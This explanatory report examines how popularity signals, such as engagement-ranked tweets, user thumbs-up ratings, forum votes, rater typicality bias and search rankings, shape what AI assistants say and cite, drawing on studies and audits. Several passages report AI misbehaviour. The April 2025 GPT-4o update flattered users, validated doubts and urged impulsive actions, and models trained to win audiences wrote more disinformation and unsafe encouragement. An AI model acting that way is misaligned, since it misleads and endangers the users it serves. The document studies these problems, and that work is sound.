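Xing and colleagues then examined the Llama model's wrong answers to the science questions. After training on short, popular tweets, the model gave no reasoning in 75% of them, compared with 30% after training on tweets chosen only for being short. Something about the popular tweets besides their brevity seems to have caused the difference, though the study could not identify what. Duplicate tweets do not explain it, because they were more common in the control group. The junk tweets were more negative and somewhat angrier, much like those that Twitter's engagement ranking favoured in the trial by Milli and colleagues.

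The researchers also tried to repair the model. Asking it to criticise and revise its own answers increased the number of errors. Six rounds of criticism from a stronger model reduced how often it skipped reasoning to near the original level, but the stronger model also supplied some of the facts and logic. Further instruction tuning helped too, but even with 50,000 examples, containing 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, the best results were still 17.3 points worse than the original model's on ARC-Challenge, 9 on RULER and 17.4 on AdvBench. These were general-purpose examples, so training aimed at reasoning or safety might have repaired more.

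In a second version of the experiment, a language model sorted tweets into junk and high quality by content rather than popularity, and agreed with human judges 76% of the time. Training Llama 3 8B only on the junk lowered its ARC-Challenge score from 76.6 to 67.7, but the loss disappeared when the mixture included 20% high-quality tweets. The risk score was 84.4 with junk and 83.8 without, so even the tweets judged good weakened the model's resistance to harmful instructions.

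The damage also depended on how strongly each batch of text changed the model. When the team made these changes ten times smaller, the gap between junk and control on RULER shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. The experiment used about 1.2 million tokens from one platform, compared with 300 billion in GPT-3's training, and put them all at the end, undiluted by other text. The researchers say they were not trying to imitate training from scratch. A filter like DataComp-LM's might also remove many such tweets before training, though the study did not test this.

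AdvBench measures whether a model complies with harmful requests. The study did not test whether the models had become more likely to suggest a dangerous stunt in reply to a harmless request, like the one the girl made in the Alexa case.

### Clicks in pretraining

Clicks are the largest record of attention that search companies hold, but they do not appear to be a direct source of pretraining data. As described earlier, Google chose not to pretrain its base Gemini models on clicks. The US District Court for the District of Columbia, citing testimony from witnesses for Microsoft and OpenAI, noted that Google's competitors apparently do not use click-and-query data for their base models either.

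The evidence dates from 2025 and may not describe newer models. It concerned training on records of queries and clicks, not using those records to choose web pages. A company could keep click logs out of pretraining and still select pages using a search ranking shaped by clicks, and the court made no finding on whether Google does this.

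## How frequent text becomes the typical answer

An assistant that answers without searching relies on what its language model learned in training. During pretraining, the model scores best when its probabilities match how often each word comes next in the training text. Suppose the phrase "my favourite tree is the" appears 100 times, followed by "oak" 60 times, "maple" 30 times and "yew" 10 times. A model that learned this phrase perfectly would give the three words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Real models also learn from similar phrases, so they can make predictions for wording that never appeared in training.

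Software that always picked the most likely word would answer "oak" every time. Many assistants instead draw a word at random according to the words' probabilities, which are adjusted by a setting called temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while 0.5 squares them before rescaling, which raises oak's share to 78% and cuts yew's to 2%.

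### How far frequency explains answers

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined saved versions of Olmo, a family of models with published training data, and found that the more often a fact appeared in that data, the more likely the model was to recall it. This link grew stronger as training went on. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) used a model's internal representations to estimate how often terms had appeared in its training data. These representations contained information that the model's answer probabilities did not.

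A word's overall frequency is a much worse guide to which answer a model will give when many are correct. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", usually eight times each. In only 14 of the 96 categories was the top answer also the word most common in general text among all the answers given. For example, "potato" is more common in general text than "carrot", but 92% of the answers for a vegetable were "carrot" and only 4 of 828 were "potato". The top answer's average share was 63%, compared with the 12% expected if models had drawn their answers in proportion to word frequency.

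This result does not rule out an effect of frequency in context. "Potato" turns up in recipes and farming reports, whereas "carrot" may be the usual example when someone names a vegetable. Parikh did not count words by context, but did test several models that had only been pretrained. Out of about six leading answers per category, these models ranked the eventual favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Much of the preference therefore seems to come from pretraining, although later training makes it far stronger.

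### Popular misconceptions

Models can learn common errors the same way they learn common facts. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tests for "imitative falsehoods", false answers that models learn from human writing. The models of the time were much less truthful than people, even though the questions required no specialised knowledge. *TruthfulQA* predicted that making models larger was unlikely to solve the problem. A larger model predicts its training text more accurately, including the misconceptions in it.

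Those scores describe models from 2021, and there is little good evidence on how the newest models do on the same questions. *TriEval* (2026) used 30 of those questions and reported scores of 40% for Llama 3 8B and 63% for Mistral 7B, both small and dated models. Claude Haiku scored zero because it wrote explanations where the test required single letters. *TriEval* attributes the most common mistakes to myths widely repeated online, but a test of 30 questions is weak support for that explanation.

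*MedRedFlag* (2026) offers more recent evidence from real health questions that contained a false assumption. GPT-5 addressed the assumption in 88% of its answers but went along with it in 73%, so at least 61% of the answers did both. Such an answer might explain that a remedy does not work and then describe how to take it. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged the same answers, the figures were 92% and 74%. The questions contained false assumptions of all kinds, not just widespread ones, so the results don't show whether the model goes along with common misconceptions more often than with others.

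### The typicality-bias account

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and then on preferences. The finished model gives less varied answers than the original. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute part of this to typicality bias, a tendency of raters to prefer familiar text. They describe the reward that an answer earns as

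reward = true usefulness + α × log(earlier probability)

The earlier probability is how likely the answer was before preference training, which serves as a measure of how familiar it is. The weight α (alpha) is the strength of the raters' bias. Preference training raises the expected reward but also applies a penalty, with weight β (beta), for moving away from the earlier model. The best solution to this trade-off is

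new probability ∝ (earlier probability)^γ × exp(true usefulness / β)

where γ (gamma) is 1 + α/β. If raters have any bias towards familiar text, γ is greater than 1. When several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them and drops out, so training simply raises the earlier probabilities to the power γ.

Suppose three answers start at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α equals β, so γ is 2. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38. Dividing each by 0.38 gives the second column below. The third column shows a stronger bias, when α is four times β.

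| Earlier probability | After training, γ = 2 | After training, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Squaring has the same effect here as lowering the temperature to 0.5, except that training builds it into the model.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured how probable each answer was under two models that had only been pretrained. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, and moving from one standard deviation below average typicality to one above raised an answer's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

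These estimates cannot be put straight into the formula to find γ for a real model, because Zhang and colleagues calculated them from the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that improbable text is often defective, so raters may sometimes prefer typical answers because they are clearer or better written.

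The bias looks weaker in four other preference datasets. Raters preferred the more probable answer in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the model used to measure probability, compared with 50% by chance. These comparisons did not control for correctness, and GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one dataset. Machine ratings may add their own bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that reward models, which learn to predict ratings and then replace the raters during training, may favour the style of the language models that supplied much of their data.

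### Where in training the variety goes

Typicality bias in preference data can explain only the narrowing that happens during preference training. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems that Tulu 3, an open model, wrote at each stage of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) did the same for two versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. The table shows how much of the original model's variety remained. Both studies measured differences in meaning, but with different software and tasks, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

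| Model | After example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B | 46% | 24% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 38% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 62% | 39% |

All three models lost more variety while learning from example answers than in preference training. Karouzos and colleagues link the difference between the Olmo versions to their training data. The Think version learned from answers written by only two other models, while the Instruct version used a broader mix. Other results differ. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that example answers preserved variety and preference training reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' answers vary more than the text they should match.

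Some of the lost variety consists of wrong answers, and losing those does no harm. To exclude them, Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements on correct answers alone. On a programming test, 38% of the drop in variety remained. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained, so most of the drop on that test came from a narrower range of correct answers.

Training on example answers can also make a model favour a response that was not typical of the web. When Parikh asked models to "pick a word", 46% of answers were "serendipity". The largest Olmo model tested never gave that answer in 199 attempts after pretraining, but gave it 14% of the time after learning from example answers, although the word appeared in only 395 of the 2.15 million examples. Similarly, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern, with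 a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories used in the later training of one open model. A typical answer may therefore reflect a few thousand examples that a developer chose, and be a poor guide to what is popular online.

### Similar answers from different models

Different models tend to give similar answers to the same open-ended request, so people using different assistants may still get similar suggestions. Jiang and colleagues gave each model 100 such requests and collected 50 answers to each. They converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how similar the lists were. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a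 self-help page, word for word.

A similarity score of 0.8 doesn't by itself show that two answers share the same idea. Jiang and colleagues compared it with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which fell between 0.1 and 0.2, but they state in a revised version of their paper that this is not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues compared pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. Neither study measured how similar people's answers would be.

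Parikh's census avoids the scoring problem by matching single words exactly, and it compares models with people in 20 categories. The most common answer in a category made up 69% of the models' answers on average, but only 36% of people's. For a tree, "oak" made up 95% of the models' answers and 31% of people's. Models also rarely gave some answers that people often think of, such as "orange", which 14% of people named as their first fruit but which appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers. The human figures came from American undergraduates in about 2004, who were listing as many examples as they could. A wider group would probably have given more varied answers, which would make the gap larger.

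Newer models are not clearly less conventional. In four of the six major model families, later releases gave more conventional answers, though Anthropic's Claude became less conventional again in some of its fifth-generation models. Reasoning before answering made 22 of 25 models more conventional. Asking for something unusual helped only a little. When Parikh asked an earlier group of 44 models for an unusual fruit, 78% of the answers were durian or rambutan.

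If several assistants favour the same harmful answer to an open-ended request, it could reach users of all of them. The favourites in the census were harmless words such as "hammer" and "rose", though, and one-word answers may not predict how models respond to requests for an activity or medical advice.

### Approval as a training target

Preference training can also use popularity directly, by treating votes as rewards. Reddit and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, contain many pairs of answers to the same question with different scores. A developer can label the higher-scoring answer as preferred and train a model towards it. Earlier answers have more time to collect votes, so to reduce this advantage a developer can use only pairs in which the later answer scored higher. This does not remove the herding found in the comment-voting trial described earlier, where a single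 false upvote attracted real ones. It also does not show whether voters checked that an answer was correct or safe. Developers of leading assistants rarely release their preference data, so it is hard to tell how much these votes have shaped current models.

Training on ratings from an assistant's own users is better documented publicly. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting this behaviour.

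The tests before launch also relied partly on users' approval. OpenAI tested the update with a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and most of its automatic evaluations looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI had no specific test for excessive agreement and decided to launch. It has since promised to block launches over such problems even when user tests look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had already blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

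OpenAI's account is good evidence that approval can hide a safety problem, but weaker evidence that the ratings caused it. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI thought several changes might have caused the behaviour together. OpenAI published no comparison of the model with and without the new reward.

El and Zou (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two versions of each message. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions. In a variant called text feedback, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

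GPT-4o then checked new messages for harmful content. The table shows the percentage it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| Type of content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populism in election messages | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
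| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

The 188.6% rise in disinformation highlighted in the paper's abstract is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell. Most of the other changes were small increases, and across both training methods, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. Some of the flagged errors were fairly minor. In one, a trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the news article gave a figure of at least 78.

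The last row of the table is closest to the penny challenge. Training added about three or four posts per thousand that encouraged unsafe behaviour. El and Zou compared the trained models with the originals, but not with models trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the change could come from the extra training itself, as it did in the "Brain Rot" experiment. The audience was also simulated. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), but El and Zou did not test election messages or social media posts on real people.

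### From typical to harmful

The formula from *Verbalized Sampling* helps show when a typical answer is likely to be harmful. Suppose that before preference training, a model suggests the penny stunt with a probability of 50% and two safe challenges with probabilities of 30% and 20%. If raters saw no difference between the three, a γ of 2 would raise the stunt to 66%. But raters who recognise the danger will mark it down, and if they rate its usefulness lower by three times β, its probability falls to about 9%. Without typicality bias, the same penalty would cut it to about 5%, so the bias weakens the correction but does not cancel it.

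The bias can also make a model safer. A dangerous stunt is probably a rare answer to "tell me a challenge to do", since people have written far more about press-ups and puzzles. If the stunt starts at 1%, alongside safe answers at 50%, 30% and 19%, squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to total 100% cuts it to about 0.03% before raters apply any penalty. Sampling for variety, a proposed remedy for repetitive answers, could bring some of those rare answers back.

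The greater risk is a harmful answer that is both common and hard for raters to spot, such as a plausible false cure. Raters may believe it themselves and mark it as correct, and its familiarity would make them favour it even more. The HelpSteer test could not detect this because it relied on the raters' own judgments of correctness.

None of these studies compared how often a harmful idea appears in the training text with how often it appears in answers to innocent requests. *MedRedFlag* measured how a model responds to false assumptions that users supply, and El and Zou measured posts that models wrote to win an audience. Olmo's public training data and saved versions would make a direct test possible. Researchers could count how often dangerous challenges and false cures appear in the data, then ask the model for a challenge or a remedy at each stage of training and see which ones it suggests.

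## Retrieval: which pages assistants fetch and cite

Web search gives an assistant facts that its language model never learned, but it also lets search rankings influence what the assistant tells people. The US District Court for the District of Columbia cites a Microsoft witness's testimony that AI products treat search results as fact, so the quality of the results directly affects the quality of the answers.

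*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Google AI Overview declared Jake Paul the winner of his boxing match against Anthony Joshua hours before it was due to start. The Overview cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said that Paul had won.

Assistants can also make errors when they don't search. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, sent 4,706 queries to Google and five AI search systems. One of them, GPT-4o with an optional search tool, usually cited no web pages. In a separate test, it correctly named the capitals of 249 countries and territories without searching. But when the researchers asked what caused the boxer Ricky Hatton's death, which was in the news at the time, it answered that he was alive.

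### How an assistant searches

An assistant that searches usually writes its own queries. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected daily answers to 651 questions about home internet in the United States for 90 days. They then sent the same questions through the companies' developer interfaces, which reveal the queries each model writes. For ChatGPT, the interface also lists the pages the search returned. They used the small models GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, so larger models may search differently.

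ChatGPT turned each question into about four keyword queries and kept 43% of the user's words. It added the current year in 23% of its queries and a brand the user had not mentioned in 28%. Gemini turned each question into about three questions that stayed closer to the original, and it rarely added a year (2%) or a brand (5%).

These additions can bring popularity into the search before any ranking happens. Adding the current year to a query favours recent pages. The added brands came largely from the model's memory. ChatGPT's model wrote a brand into its queries 67% of the time if it also recommended that brand when it could not search, compared with 11% for other brands. If models treat activities the same way, a model that strongly associates the word "challenge" with a famous stunt might search for that stunt by name. Rewriting could also help, since a query for "indoor challenges for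 children" would match fewer stunts than "a challenge to do". Chen and Koudas studied only commercial questions, so their results don't show which effect is more likely.

The models also wrote new queries every time. When ChatGPT answered the same question twice in one day, the two sets of queries overlapped by 2.7% and the cited pages by 15%. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get answers based on different pages. This should weaken the entrenchment that Cho and Roy predicted for a search engine that shows everyone the same list.

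The queries then go to a search index. Microsoft's Copilot uses Bing, and a witness in the Google case said Copilot relies heavily on Bing's ranking, which also determines the order of its citations. Meta has an agreement to use Google's search results. OpenAI had problems with the quality of results from outside providers and asked Google for a partnership. Google declined, and OpenAI began building its own index.

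Google's Gemini models use FastSearch, a system that produces a short ranked list based on RankEmbed's signals. Google learns those signals partly from clicks. FastSearch is quicker than Google's ordinary search because it retrieves fewer documents, but its results are of lower quality. The court did not explain in its opinion which parts of the full ranking FastSearch leaves out. If FastSearch skips some of the checks on page quality, clicks could influence Gemini's answers more than they influence ordinary search results, but no public evidence settles this. Outside developers can use Google's search results through its Vertex AI product, but they receive only information taken from the results, not FastSearch's ranked list.

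Many assistants then rank the results again. Perplexity, for example, fetches snippets from the pages it finds, ranks them, and gives them to a language model to combine into an answer.

In the tests by Chen and Koudas, ChatGPT's search returned an average of 26 pages per question, and the answer cited three. ChatGPT cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first, 12.2% of those ranked 6 to 10, and 3.5% of those ranked 11 to 20. It cited only pages that its search had returned.

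Chen and Koudas also compared pages from the same website to find out why ChatGPT cited some more than others. How often the search returned a page, and how often it placed the page in the top five, explained 32% of the variation. Fourteen features of the pages themselves, such as length, age and how well the title matched the questions, explained only 2.8%. Much of the selection therefore happens during the search, before the model starts writing. Chen and Koudas could not identify most of the signals behind the search ranking. Pages closer in meaning to the queries tended to rank higher, but this explained little of the ranking.

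### How retrieval models learn what is relevant

Modern search systems often match queries to pages with a retrieval model. The model converts the query, q, and each passage, d, into lists of numbers called embeddings. It then multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products to get the passage's score, s(q, d).

To train the model, developers take a query, a passage labelled as relevant (d⁺), and some other passages that they assume are not. Training adjusts the embeddings to increase

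exp(s(q, d⁺)) / Σ exp(s(q, d))

where the sum includes the relevant passage and all the others. Suppose the relevant passage scores 2 and two others score 1 and 0. The result is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or 0.67. If training raises the first score to 3 and leaves the others alone, the result rises to 0.84.

A retrieval model learns what counts as relevant from its training labels. MS MARCO, a widely used dataset from Microsoft, pairs Bing queries with passages that human judges marked as relevant. Two related datasets, ORCAS and MS MARCO Web Search, use Bing users' clicks as labels instead. A model trained on clicks can learn to favour the features that attract them, even in pages nobody has clicked on.

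Human labels avoid the biases in clicks but can introduce others. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrieval models on 14 collections of human-written passages and AI-written versions with the same meaning. The five models trained mainly on relevance labels all favoured the AI-written versions on all 14 collections, though some of the differences were not statistically significant. The other eight models showed no consistent preference.

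To test whether the labels were responsible, the researchers took three models that had not learned from relevance labels and trained them on MS MARCO. The table shows the share of the top five places that went to human-written passages in the MS MARCO collection, with higher places counting more. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

| Model | Before training on labels | After training on labels |
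|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 64% | 51% |
| E5 | 55% | 48% |
| SimCSE | 69% | 47% |

All three models moved towards AI-written text, although this mostly removed a preference for human writing instead of creating a strong preference for AI.

Huang and colleagues attribute the change to style. Passages that judges had marked as relevant were easier for a language model to predict than the rest of the collection, and AI-written passages are also easier to predict than human ones. A retrieval model can therefore learn to treat predictable wording as a sign of relevance, much as human raters seem to favour familiar text. The effect on any one passage is small, since the correlation between predictability and score was about 0.02 to 0.03.

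A further experiment supports this explanation. The usual training method compares relevant passages partly with others that match the query's words but have no relevance label. Models trained this way gave AI-written passages 55% of the top places on average. When the researchers compared relevant passages only with passages relevant to other queries, so that both groups had a similar style, the share fell to 51%, but the models also became worse at finding relevant passages. Removing the part of each embedding associated with AI-written text left between 10% and 67% of the original bias, depending on the model. Huang and colleagues accept that other differences between the passages may have contributed.

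This preference is separate from popularity, but their effects could combine. Websites that use AI to rewrite whatever is trending might gain a small advantage over the original reports.

Assistants cite a substantial amount of AI-written text. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A detection program classed about 16% of the cited pages it could check as AI-generated, ranging from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. These figures may be too low, because the program missed 31% of a sample of articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. The study did not check ordinary search results for the same questions, so it cannot show whether the assistants favoured AI-written pages or encountered many of them.

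### Whether assistants cite popular websites

Most audits find that AI assistants cite less popular websites than ordinary search does, which suggests that they don't simply copy the popularity built into search rankings. Grossman and colleagues compared Google's ordinary results, its AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 7,439 queries for which all three provided sources. They measured popularity with Tranco, a public ranking of websites that researchers use to estimate traffic. The table shows how often each system's sources came from the 1,000 most popular sites.

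| System | All sources | Top source only |
|---|---|---|
| Google's ordinary results | 37.8% | 52.7% |
| AI Overviews | 36.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini | 27.9% | 32.6% |

AI Overviews were close to ordinary search across all sources but differed much more at the top of the list, where people are most likely to look.

Kirsten and colleagues found a similar but smaller difference across a wider range of sites. Of the sites in Google's ordinary results, 89% were in the top million, compared with 81% to 86% for the five AI systems.

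One reason for the difference is that many large publishers don't let Gemini use their pages. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, including the BBC and The New York Times, that Google's other two systems cited but Gemini never did. All 21 blocked Google-Extended, the setting that controls whether Gemini may use a site's content. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok blocked it too, which may keep some viral posts out of Gemini's answers. However, even after the researchers accounted for blocking, Gemini and AI Overviews cited popular sites less often than ordinary search did.

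Less popular sources were not necessarily more suitable. Both AI systems were less likely than ordinary search to cite government and educational institutions, though no more likely to cite sites with security threats. Gemini was also more likely to cite websites that publicly funded US facilities block for children under the Children's Internet Protection Act. Few other audit results bear directly on suitability. This one suggests that relying less on popular sites does not by itself protect children.

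*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares six AI search engines with Google and Bing, using 55,936 queries. How the popularity of the cited sites compares depends on the product. The table shows the median Tranco rank of the sites each search engine cited, where a lower number means a more popular site.

| Search engine | Median rank |
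|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 713 |
| Google | 746 |
| Perplexity | 1,362 |
| Google AI Mode | 1,809 |
| Bing | 2,412 |
| Grok | 2,507 |
| Gemini | 3,805 |
| Copilot | 3,912 |

All the AI products except ChatGPT cited less popular sites than Google did, but Perplexity and AI Mode cited more popular ones than Bing. Kirsten and colleagues also found an exception in OpenAI's GPT-4o: when it could choose whether to search, the sites it cited had a median rank of 1,124, compared with 2,352 for Google's ordinary results. The GPT-4o median leaves out sites outside the top million and is based on few citations, because the model averaged only one link for every four queries.

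### YouTube and the three meanings of "popular"

*Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites* (Deda, 2026), a study by the search-marketing company SE Ranking, seems to point the other way. The company examined 50,807 health searches made from Berlin in December 2025. YouTube was the most cited website in AI Overviews, with 20,621 of 465,823 citations (4.43%), but came 11th in Google's ordinary results for the same searches.

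The gap may be smaller than these positions suggest. Google often shows YouTube videos in special panels, which the study did not count as ordinary results. The article also reports that AI Overviews cited YouTube 3.5 times as often as the German health portal netdoktor.de, but its counts give a ratio of 2.7. SE Ranking sells tools for tracking citations in AI answers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that these citations differ from ordinary search results.

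Even without these problems, the YouTube result would not contradict the other audits, because "popular" can mean three different things. Site popularity is how much traffic a whole website gets. Page engagement is how much attention one page or video gets. Concentration is how unevenly an assistant spreads its citations among websites, which researchers often measure with the Gini index:

G = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

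Here xᵢ is the number of citations that site i receives, n is the number of cited sites, and x̄ is the average number of citations per site. The sum covers every pair of sites, counted in both directions. The index is 0 if every site receives the same number of citations, and close to 1 if one of many sites receives nearly all of them.

Suppose an assistant cites five YouTube videos with fewer than a hundred views each and one page from each of five small clinics' websites. Half the citations go to one of the most popular sites in the world, but none of the pages is popular. The Gini index of citations across the six sites is 0.33. If one of the clinics' pages went viral, page engagement would rise but the index would stay the same.

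Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited YouTube more than any other site and also favoured other Google-owned sites. But AI Overviews relied less on popular sites overall, citing most large websites less often than ordinary search did. The researchers did not establish why. AI Overviews might favour Google's own services, or video might suit the questions people ask.

The YouTube figure is also weak evidence of whether AI Overviews repeat viral health claims. Of the 25 most-cited videos, 24 came from hospitals, clinics and other medical channels, but those 25 made up less than 1% of the YouTube links, so the rest could be very different. Deda also reports that about two-thirds of all citations went to sources without strong safeguards for medical accuracy. The study put general-purpose platforms in that group regardless of who made the content, so a hospital's video could count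 as less reliable than the same advice on its website. The article gives no comparable figure for ordinary search results.

The audits that measured citation concentration don't show assistants relying on a handful of sites. Zhang and colleagues found that all six AI search engines spread their citations more evenly than Google and Bing, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. Allaham and Diakopoulos calculated a Gini index of 0.68 for the four assistants they audited, taken together. The 25 most cited websites received 23.8% of the citations, while 59.1% of the websites appeared only once.

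None of these audits measured views, likes or clicks for individual pages, which would be the best test of whether viral content gets into answers. The nearest evidence comes from Chen and Koudas, who compared pages on the same website and found that those with more links from other sites received more citations. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of linking sites was associated with 33.7% more citations from Gemini but only 3.7% more from ChatGPT. The researchers counted the links after collecting the citations, so some of the links may have resulted from the citations.

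Citation audits can also miss pages that influence an answer without appearing in it. In one study, ChatGPT's search often returned Reddit threads, but the odds that ChatGPT cited a thread were only 0.3 times the odds for other pages at the same rank. The study did not test whether the uncited threads affected what ChatGPT wrote.

### How closely assistants follow ordinary search

The popularity signals in a search ranking can carry over to assistants only if they use similar results. AI Overviews do so to some extent. In the German health study, 36% of the pages they cited were in Google's top 10 for the same search, and 74% were in the top 100. Grossman and colleagues found a similar overlap for their mixture of queries, equivalent to about three shared pages in lists of about nine.

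Chen and Koudas found much less overlap when they checked search results for the queries that the models had written. Of the pages ChatGPT retrieved, 97% were not in Google's top 50 results for any query behind the same answer, and 99% were not in Bing's top 30. Even Gemini, which uses Google Search, mostly cited pages outside Google's top 50. FastSearch's shorter ranking process might explain part of this, but Chen and Koudas did not test it. About half of ChatGPT's pages came from websites that did appear in Google's top 50, so the systems often chose different pages from the same sites.

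A page's rank in ordinary search is therefore a poor guide to whether ChatGPT or Gemini will find it, at least for commercial questions like these. It is a better guide for AI Overviews. ChatGPT's own search ranking may still use links, clicks or other popularity counts that outsiders cannot see.

Google also seems cautious about showing AI Overviews for suddenly popular subjects. Grossman and colleagues found them for 51.5% of a representative sample of real queries but only 8.1% of trending ones. Among the trending queries, they appeared for 4.8% of those that had started trending in the past five days and 12.7% of older ones. Google may be waiting for reliable sources to agree, though the study could not confirm this. If so, the policy would reduce the risk in the first hours of a viral story.

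### What sways the model's own choices

Once a search returns pages, a language model may rerank them or choose which to use. Wan and colleagues tested this choice in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) by giving models web pages that disagreed about controversial questions. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page seemed to the question and largely ignored features that people value, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. Later experiments have tested other cues, including dates, prestige, position and brand names.

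Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, asked seven models to rank 100 passages for each of 129 queries. The researchers then added a false publication date to every passage and asked the models to rank them again. They dated the first-ranked passage 1926, the second 1927, and so on up to 2025 for the last. All seven models moved passages with newer dates up. The average date in the top ten shifted 0.8 to 4.8 years later, depending on the model and the set of queries, and one passage moved 95 places.

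Each place in the original ranking corresponded to one year, so a shift of 4.8 years means the passages in the new top ten had ranked an average of 4.8 places lower before. Completely reversing the list would have shifted the top ten by 90 years, so relevance still mattered much more than dates. Any reshuffling would have made the top ten newer, since it started with the oldest dates. The next ten passages usually became newer too, which is better evidence of a real preference for newer dates.

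In a second test, the researchers used pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. They dated the passage a model preferred to 1980 and the other to 2025, which reversed up to 25% of the choices on average. The models, which included GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, are now old, and the larger versions were generally less affected. If newer models behave similarly, both the search engine's freshness system and the reranker could favor a new page about a stunt because of its date.

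Prestige can change a model's choices too. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend one of ten computer science papers for each of 250 questions. They then swapped details such as authors, journals and citation counts between prestigious and obscure papers, leaving the titles and abstracts unchanged. The models changed 39.2% of their recommendations. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash changed between 22% and 27% of theirs, while Llama 3.1 8B changed 63%.

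After the swap, only 40.9% of the changed recommendations went to a paper with more prestigious details than the original choice. In another test, the researchers gave impressive details to papers of middling prestige and left the others alone. This changed 21.7% of recommendations, and 68.2% of those changes favoured the more prestigious paper. But the models chose the papers given impressive details only slightly more often than chance, and GPT-5.4 and Claude chose them slightly less often. The models also ran at their default settings, which can produce different answers to the same prompt, so some of the changes may have been random.

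Academic prestige is partly a popularity signal because it depends on how often other researchers cite a paper or its authors. In a pilot study with three small models, a paper's own citation count had a weight of 0.14 out of 1. Two measures of citations to its authors' work had a combined weight of 0.48, and the prestige of the journal or conference had a weight of 0.35. The authors' institutions had almost no effect.

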